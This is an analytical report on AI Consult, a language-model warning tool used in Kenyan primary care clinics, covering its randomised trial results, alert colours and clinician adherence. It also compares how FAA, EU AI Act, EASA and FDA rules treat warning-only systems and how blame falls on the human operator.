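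### From a button to an automatic check

The first version, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when clinicians clicked a button. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Clinicians often didn't ask when they felt sure of the diagnosis, so the tool could not catch mistakes they didn't suspect.

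Clinicians gave a thumbs-up to 99.5% of the responses they rated, but they often didn't act on the advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 visits in which the clinician had asked for the most detailed advice. In 62% of them, the clinician changed nothing in response. In 362 visits, the clinician went ahead with a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice.

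The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically. When a clinician fills in an important field and moves on, the software sends the record so far to the model, without the patient's name. These fields cover the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medication. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
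|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell, which the clinician can open or ignore |
| Red | Safety-critical problem | A pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing |

AI Consult is still a warning-only system. Only its red alerts interrupt the clinician, and although they can hold up typing, they can't change or block a prescription. After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can leave everything as it was.

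Penda had trouble deciding when the model should read the record. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. If the check runs earlier, the notes may be unfinished. In one test version, acknowledging a red pop-up triggered another check, which could produce another red warning about a half-written note. Penda added the green tick because clinicians who saw nothing waited in case a warning was coming.

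AI Consult's prompt describes each colour and gives examples rather than setting a numerical threshold, so Penda adjusts when warnings appear by rewriting the prompt. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and heart rate, trigger a red warning. Gaps in the patient's history also triggered one at first, but Penda relaxed this rule because writing such complete notes would have required too big a change in how its clinicians worked.

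### The randomised trial

The best evidence on AI Consult comes from Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. The staff who phoned patients and the physicians who judged each event did not know which group each patient was in.

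Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had AI Consult and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show that the tool helps patients.

WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures after adjustment, although there were slightly more failures with the tool before adjustment. Adjusting was reasonable because both groups had patients at all 16 clinics but in different proportions. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool and 9% of those in the other group. But the benefit would be more convincing if it also appeared in the raw counts.

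The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers had planned it to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, and their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Even a small benefit could justify the model's fees of 4 cents per patient. If the tool prevented one failure per 1,000 patients, the fees would come to $40 per failure prevented, though software and staff time would add to that.

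The trial may understate how much the tool helps clinicians who have never used it. The trial began four days after an earlier study of AI Consult ended in the same clinics, so some clinicians in the control group had probably just used the tool for 11 weeks. Anything they had learned from it would narrow the gap between the groups.

AI Consult did improve the records. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool for each of the diagnosis, treatment plan and notes. However, clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so the physicians may have been rating some of the model's own writing. The trial found no clear difference in several decisions, such as whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents per patient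 lower with the tool, but the researchers did not plan that analysis in advance.

The physicians also examined 1,000 red warnings. They judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of cases and unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Hospital sepsis alerts are right far less often, partly because sepsis is much rarer than mistakes in ordinary visits.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The physicians judged 72% of the clinicians' responses clinically unjustified. False alarms can't explain most of that, so making the model more accurate would probably help less than finding out why clinicians follow only part of its advice.

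Reviewers linked none of the 33 hospitalisations and deaths during the trial to the tool. That is reassuring about common harms, but the trial was too small to rule out rare ones.

### The earlier study and its coaching

The earlier study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), ran at 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. The 57 clinicians with access handled 20,589 of the study's visits, and the 49 without it handled 18,990.

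A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a score of 1 or 2 as an error. The table shows how much lower the error rates were among clinicians with AI Consult.

| Type of error | First month | Remaining seven weeks |
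|---|---|---|
| History | 17% | 32% |
| Tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (not significant) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (not significant) | 13% |

In the later period, AI Consult prevented a diagnostic error in about one in 18 visits and a treatment error in about one in 14. These are useful gains, but the figures imply that the panel still found treatment errors in about half of the visits with the tool.

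To see whether clinicians acted on warnings, Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that at least one part of the record was still red when last checked. The model also checked the control group's records, without showing those clinicians the results, so Penda could calculate the same figure for them. At the start, both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red, so seeing the warnings made little difference.

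Penda found several reasons for this. The system had slowed as more clinicians used it, so warnings arrived late. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Penda rewrote the software to respond in less than three seconds on average, and changed the prompt so that the model stopped asking for tests the clinics didn't offer. From March it also coached clinicians to write notes during the visit, chose respected colleagues to promote the tool, and told each clinician how their left-in-red rate ranked among their peers'.

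The share of visits left in red then fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other. Korom and colleagues attribute much of this improvement to the coaching, but the software had also improved, and the clinicians had had a month of practice. The difference in error reduction between the two periods is also not statistically significant, with p-values of about 0.07 for treatment and 0.18 for diagnosis when calculated from the published confidence intervals.

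The randomised trial added no incentives to use the tool, yet clinicians followed at least part of the advice in 77% of the red warnings that the physicians examined. Faster software may explain much of this, or habits from the coaching may have lasted. Penda could separate the two effects by coaching clinicians at only some clinics, chosen at random, and using the same software at all of them.

Coaching also didn't work for everyone. The left-in-red rate fell to zero for the best tenth of clinicians, but it rose again towards the end among those with the highest rates. Telling clinicians their rank probably has little effect on those who have disengaged.

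Responding to warnings may lengthen visits. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it, a serious problem for a busy clinic. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time may shrink with practice or better software.

Patients whose clinicians had the tool did not report significantly better results. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, but Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients. Patients' behavior after a visit is also an unreliable guide to the quality of their care. Those given inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate medication (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

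Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths, and the model had produced red warnings in both fatal cases. One patient was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician was in the control group and could not see the warnings. The other was an infant with low oxygen whose clinician had access to the tool. That death happened early in the first month, when red warnings did not appear reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Reviewers found no case in which the model's advice caused harm, but this method catches only harm that someone notices and reports.

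OpenAI funded the study, helped analyse it and chose the physicians who rated the records, and several of its employees were authors. The physicians were blinded, which limits the room for bias, but they often disagreed, and their agreement on whether a visit contained an error was only modestly better than chance. The randomised trial is more independent because the Gates Foundation funded it and it used a separate panel, although some of its authors work for Penda.

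### Learning, or writing for the model

Clinicians with AI Consult also triggered fewer red warnings as the study went on. The share of their visits in which at least one part of the record got a red warning on its first check fell from 45% to 35%. In the control group, it stayed between 45% and 50%, so changes to the prompt can't explain the fall.

Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. Another possibility is that they learned to write notes the model would rate well. They had reason to, because their managers were ranking them by its colour ratings. By the end, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it.

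If clinicians were only writing for the model, another language model's ratings should show a larger improvement than physicians' ratings. The researchers had GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, rate the same kind of records. Its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors and a 47% reduction in history errors, compared with 13% and 32% in the physicians' ratings. The researchers acknowledge that clinicians may have been adapting to the measure. But the physicians never saw the colours and still found fewer errors, so adapting to the measure can't be the whole explanation.

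The largest improvement was in history-taking, which is also the easiest to improve on paper. A clinician can add a line about an examination that was hurried or never happened, and a physician who reads only the record can't tell. Prescriptions are harder to fake because they determine what the patient takes home. The share of visits whose first treatment check was red fell by 10 to 15 percentage points, which is better evidence of learning. However, the model may also flag fewer prescriptions when the notes justify them more fully.

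The most likely answer is a mixture of the two. Sending actors to the clinics with rehearsed symptoms would show what clinicians actually ask and prescribe. Penda may also already have data on whether the tool teaches lasting skills. If the tool does, clinicians who used it in early 2025 and then joined the trial's control group should have done better in the trial than control clinicians who had never had the automatic version.

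### What the colours are worth

The physicians' ratings also show how well the final colour matched the quality of care. The table gives the share of visits in which they found an error:

| Final colour | Diagnosis | Treatment | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

The colours are informative for diagnosis and treatment but useless for tests, so Penda would do better to drop the test check or rewrite its prompt.

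AI Consult's green tick deserves the most caution. Physicians judged that a third of the visits with a green tick for treatment contained a treatment error. Disagreement among the physicians probably inflates that figure, but the tick still offers much more reassurance than the evidence supports. Most warning systems show nothing when they find no problem, while AI Consult shows a sign of approval, which could make automation bias worse. A neutral sign that the check has finished would also stop clinicians from waiting for a warning, without suggesting that their decision was correct.

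Red warnings are also common. At the start, the first check was red in 45% of visits, while the industrial alarm guides recommend that only about 5% of all alarms be top-level. Making red rarer would make it stand out more, but it would move some serious problems to yellow, which clinicians can ignore. WEMU describes a yellow warning about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a fast heart rate. It prompted the clinical officer to listen to his heart, and she heard signs of a defect that she said she would otherwise have missed. A specialist later confirmed the defect.

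The model also gives bad advice. Physicians who reviewed the first version judged that 7.8% of its responses contained a potentially harmful recommendation. About 3% contained invented or inaccurate content. In one case, the model took "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", to mean female genital circumcision. Penda's own quality team had earlier found no unsafe advice in 99 visits. If the true rate were 7.8%, the chance of finding none in 99 visits would be about 1 in 3,000, so the two groups of reviewers almost certainly applied different standards or saw different kinds of advice.

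Agweyu and colleagues also report in that review that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful recommendations but only 22% of the helpful ones. The comparison is probably unfair. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that the model had mostly failed to correct a problem, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who then changed nothing would appear to have followed harmful advice, whereas following helpful advice usually required changing the plan. The danger in such cases is that the model confirms a mistake, much as a wrong green tick does.

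### Newer models and more clinics

All of these results come from GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. Penda chose it partly for its speed, since a warning is little use if it arrives after the clinician has moved on. OpenAI reported in 2025 that o3, a later model, scored twice as high as GPT-4o on the company's own health benchmark. A better model that answers quickly enough should give fewer wrong ticks and less harmful advice, but it would not by itself make clinicians act on good advice.

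Other countries are already planning to use similar tools. In January 2026, five months before the trial's results appeared, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon1000, a $50 million programme that aims to bring AI tools to 1,000 African clinics and their surrounding communities by 2028 (Adegoke, 2026, *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*). More than 50 clinics in Rwanda will test the technology first. *Rwanda to test AI-powered technology in clinics* (Africanews, 2026) reports that local experts worry about tools that work only in English, because about 75% of Rwandans speak Kinyarwanda.

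Penda's clinics had reliable digital records, their own laboratories and years of experience with decision support, so the tool may work less well in clinics without these. But clinics with lower standards of care have more errors to prevent. To settle whether patients benefit, Horizon1000 could introduce the tools at randomly chosen clinics first and compare those clinics with the ones still waiting. With 1,000 clinics, it would need to follow an average of only 139 patients at each to reach the 139,000 that Mateen thinks necessary.

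## What laws and standards require of systems that only warn

Laws differ in how they treat warning-only systems, largely because they are based on different assumptions about the person who receives the warning. US aviation rules are written for a trained crew and specify how manufacturers should get its attention. The EU's AI Act addresses the risk that the person will trust the machine too much. US law regulates medical software more strictly if a clinician would lack the time or information to check its advice.

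| Rules | Demands on the warning | Demands on the person |
|---|---|---|
| US airliner alerts | A level that matches its urgency; few false or nuisance alerts | Respond at once, soon or perhaps later, depending on the level |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A design that lets people understand it and reject its output | Competence, training and authority to oversee it |
| European AI levels for aviation | More evidence as the AI does more of the work | Full authority at the lowest level, less at higher ones |
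| US medical software | Device regulation, unless a clinician can review the basis of the advice | Independent judgement |

### Alert levels in US airliners

FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) sorts cockpit alerts in US transport aircraft by how soon the crew must know about a problem and how soon they must act. This version of the rule took effect in January 2011.

| Level | When the crew must know | When it must respond | Colour |
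|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Afterwards | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Not necessarily at once | Perhaps later | Any except red or green |

Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, for example as a light and a sound. The previous rule, from 1977, prescribed coloured lights. The FAA replaced it because alerts that combine sight, sound and touch had proved more effective.

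"Advisory" is the name of the lowest alert level, but some alerts called advisories rank higher. FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), which explains how manufacturers can meet the rule, classes resolution advisories as time-critical warnings, the most urgent kind, along with terrain warnings. It gives the milder traffic advisory as an example of a caution. A pilot may be able to leave an ordinary advisory for later, but must follow a resolution advisory within seconds.

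Aircraft manufacturers must design alerting systems to minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts. The FAA warns in its guidance that frequent false and nuisance alerts add to the crew's workload and reduce their confidence in the system, so they may ignore a real alert. It defines a false alert as one caused by a failure of the alerting system or its sensors, and a nuisance alert as an unnecessary one from equipment that is working as designed. Under these definitions, a terrain warning during a normal descent over a ridge is a nuisance alert, although most researchers would call it a false alarm. An airline could therefore accurately report very few false alerts even if its pilots heard unnecessary alerts every week.

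The rule sets no maximum number of nuisance alerts, whereas the industrial alarm standards set targets for how many alarms an operator receives. A manufacturer has to satisfy the FAA through analysis, simulation and flight tests, and the guidance recommends using pilots of varied backgrounds. This flexibility is reasonable, because one limit would hardly suit both open-door and terrain alerts. But outsiders can't tell from the rule how many nuisance alerts the FAA has accepted.

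The rule also requires that the crew cannot silence a faulty alert by accident or by reflex, and that the cockpit shows clearly when the alert is off. These requirements would not have stopped the Superjet captain at Mount Salak, who switched off his terrain warning on purpose. To prevent alarm floods, the guidance allows one message to replace several that share a cause. For instance, a single "Engine Shutdown" message can replace separate messages about the generator, the hydraulic pump and the air supply.

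These requirements cover cockpits but not control towers. The conflict alert in the Washington tower used the same signal for every degree of urgency, which would have trouble meeting the rule in a cockpit. The NTSB recommended grading tower alerts by severity, which would bring them closer to the alerts airliners already have.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to:

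- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt its operation safely

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight under Article 14 as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate.

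A supplier can easily leave operators free to disregard a system that only warns, since nothing happens unless they act. Helping operators recognize when to disregard a warning is much harder. In the laboratory, neither reminders to verify an aid's output nor explanations of its advice reliably helped people reject bad advice, so a supplier could add both and operators could still follow bad advice.

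Article 14 also has a gap when a system fails to give a warning. Its clause on automation bias concerns relying too much on a system's output, but a missed warning leaves the operator no output to disregard. Laboratory participants often missed events that their aid failed to announce, and a supplier that taught operators only to question warnings would not address that problem.

Manheim and Homewood object that the Act assumes oversight works without clearly defining what oversight requires, and leaves standards bodies to fill in the details. They warn that organisations can include a person only to meet a formal requirement, in a system never designed to take that person's judgement into account.

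The missing details have already delayed the law. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. There are now two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components in electricity, gas and water supply, and systems that prioritise emergency patients.
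- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already need an independent safety assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices.

Under the same regulation's new definition, a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software meant solely to assist users or optimise performance does not serve a safety function. A system built to warn of danger is therefore not exempt from the Act just because it leaves the action to a person. But suppliers state the purpose of their own products, so a supplier could describe a tool like GridOptions either as preventing dangerous overloads or as making better use of power lines.

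Systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly, although suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore buy an alert system in 2029 that had never met Article 14, if the supplier sold the first unit of that model before August 2028 and had not significantly changed its design. The exemption gives suppliers a reason to delay major improvements, even to learned models that become less accurate as conditions change.

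### European AI levels for aviation

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to AI in certified aircraft and air traffic equipment, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. Applying the requirements literally could lead a pilot to disregard a resolution advisory and collide with an aircraft whose crew was following theirs.

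The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has its own scale for AI. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning divides AI into three levels, each with two parts:

| Level | What the AI does | The human's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, assistance | Gathers and analyses information | Full |
| 1B, assistance | Supports decisions | Full |
| 2A, teaming by cooperation | Acts as the human directs | Full |
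| 2B, teaming by collaboration | Decides and acts while the human supervises | Partial |
| 3A, advanced automation | Decides and acts; the human steps in when alerted | Limited |
| 3B, advanced automation | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

EASA's scale follows the four functions that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens described. Warning-only systems belong at level 1, with alarms and graded alerts at 1A and specific recommendations at 1B. EASA expects more evidence at higher levels and where a failure would do more harm, so a level 1 system that warns of a possible crash can still require extensive evidence.

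"Full" authority refers to who carries out the action, and that person may have less freedom than the term suggests. TCAS follows fixed rules, so the AI levels don't apply to it, but a learned system that gave the same instructions would presumably be at 1B. Its pilots would formally have full authority but almost no discretion. If the autopilot flew the instructions, as it can on many Airbus aircraft, the system would move to level 2 or higher, although the aircraft would make the same manoeuvre.

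### Medical software that escapes device regulation

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device, which brings it under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may mean that it needs clearance or approval before sale. Congress exempted some decision support in 2016. As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains, the FDA revised its interpretation of the exemption on 6 January 2026, replacing its 2022 guidance. A corrected version followed on 29 January, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The guidance isn't binding, but it shows where the agency intends to enforce the law. Software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets all four criteria:

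1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace or continuous glucose readings.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and treatment guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

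Time-critical alerts generally fail the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time for that review. The FDA adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. The FDA's definition of that bias covers both following bad advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared, and Article 14 leaves out the second error.

The guidance's examples of devices include software that detects sepsis or stroke and alerts a clinician. On that reading, Epic's sepsis model and TREWS are both devices. The FDA does not intend to regulate software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but the same software would be a device if it predicted trouble within the next 24 hours.

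The law sensibly relies on clinicians to check the advice when they have time, and lets the FDA examine the software when they don't. But warnings about drug interactions and allergies can be exempt from regulation as devices, and in most studies doctors override more than half of medication alerts. Developers of exempt alerts don't have to show the FDA that the alerts are worth the interruption. The main harm may come from receiving hundreds of alerts, but the exemption depends on whether a doctor could check each one individually.

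To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe the intended patients, the data the software uses, how it works and how well it performed in testing. The software should also point out missing or unexpected patient data. One example in the guidance is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using a model trained on 100,000 cases. The clinician has plenty of time, but the software is still a device, partly because it does not show which factors most influenced its recommendation. A language model like the one in AI Consult would have difficulty meeting this criterion, since it can give a plausible reason for its advice that does not reflect how it produced that advice.

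In other ways the 2026 revision is more permissive. In 2022 the FDA treated software that gave one specific recommendation as a device. It now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA's commissioner presented the changes as a way to promote AI innovation. They also find it unusual that the agency made such substantial changes without asking for public comment.

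A deeper weakness of the fourth criterion is that it concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do, whereas the European court in the SCHUFA case looked at what lenders actually did with a credit score. The FDA says only that developers may sometimes need to test usability. Clinicians may read an explanation and still follow bad advice, so a stronger test would have them use the software with some wrong recommendations included and count how many they caught.

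### Who takes the blame

Rules that keep a person in charge also provide someone to blame when things go wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. Three Mile Island is one of her examples. Htin also uses the term "liability sponge" in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*.

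Htin's main example is a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

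Uber's car could drive itself, so it wasn't a warning-only system. The NTSB found that Uber had not designed it to alert the driver when it detected a need for emergency braking. The case supports Elish's argument only in part, because the driver chose to watch a show. But Uber had also given one person the job of monitoring a machine that rarely needed help, which people do badly.

Courts can also hold others responsible besides the human operator. After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court in 2007 convicted four employees of the air traffic control company of negligent homicide. Three were managers, and the court mainly criticised the practice of leaving one controller alone at night. After the Cali crash, a US jury in 2000 divided responsibility among American Airlines (75%), the supplier of the navigation data (17%) and the maker of the flight computer (8%). The jury accepted that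 the way a computer presents information can contribute to human error.

### Following a wrong warning or overriding a correct one

An operator can be blamed for overriding a warning or for following it. Htin describes social workers who use software to predict which children are at risk. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a child is harmed, and for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates. Pilots are better protected because the rule on resolution advisories specifies in advance which choice is correct. Doctors have no such rule, and a general duty to follow alerts would be dangerous because so many are false.

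Unequal blame can distort the decision. Let q be the operator's estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong, F the penalty for following wrong advice, and O the penalty for overriding correct advice. An operator who only wants to avoid punishment will override when qF > (1 − q)O, which is the same as

q > O/(O + F).

If the penalty for overriding correct advice is nine times the penalty for following wrong advice, the operator will override only when more than 90% sure that the advice is wrong. A doctor who was 80% sure that a recommendation was wrong would follow it anyway. The law may have kept the doctor in charge to catch the machine's errors, but fear of blame would keep the doctor from correcting them.

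Employers can create the same pressure without a lawsuit. Penda ranked its clinicians by how many visits they left in red, so a clinician who correctly rejected a red warning could drop in the ranking. Such a ranking should exclude overrides that a reviewer finds justified.

US courts often decide whether someone was negligent using a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. Under this formula, failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. The rule for when to check an AI adviser's answer is based on the same comparison.

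The formula can be unfair to nurses when a court applies it to one alert at a time. Suppose 1 in 25 sepsis alerts is true, as in the hourly Boston data. Suppose also, using invented figures, that examining a patient takes two minutes and that ignoring a true alert raises the patient's risk of death by 3 percentage points. Ignoring 833 alerts would then cause one death on average. Examining those 833 patients would take about 28 hours, which is little time to save a life, so a nurse who ignores any of these alerts looks negligent. But a nurse with no spare minutes cannot examine everyone. The hospital could have hired another nurse or reduced the number of alerts, so a court should apply the formula to the hospital's decisions as well.

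Htin similarly proposes that organisations that use AI should have a duty to design the operator's job around human abilities and to train people for the system's failures. If a system caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume its developers negligent unless they showed that they had followed a recognised safety standard. Developers and user organisations would both have to monitor the system in use and report failures.

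The proposal's main strength is that it puts more of the burden on the people who can fix the system. However, Htin would also treat it as a breach of duty to use an opaque model in high-stakes work without displaying its uncertainty and the data it relied on. This goes beyond the evidence. Such displays have not reliably helped people reject bad advice, so companies might add them mainly as a legal defence. A duty to test whether operators catch wrong advice would be harder to satisfy with a display that nobody uses.

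The best reply to Elish is that people judge more carefully when they know they will have to answer for a decision. Laboratory experiments on personal accountability support this. Removing all responsibility from operators could therefore make them worse at catching a machine's mistakes. But participants in those experiments did not face prison, and strong threats may have different effects. An operator who fears prosecution may follow every warning, or hide mistakes that others could have learned from. The experiments support asking operators to explain their decisions to colleagues more than they support putting operators on trial.

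Holding operators responsible also can't improve a decision they had no real chance to make well. According to Gaube and colleagues, the most critical danger of badly designed oversight is that it can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. A doctor who has the patient's record, the authority to change a prescription and ten minutes to reconsider it can fairly be held responsible for the result. The officer on Deepwater Horizon had neither the time nor a procedure, so the company bears much of the responsibility for her decisions.
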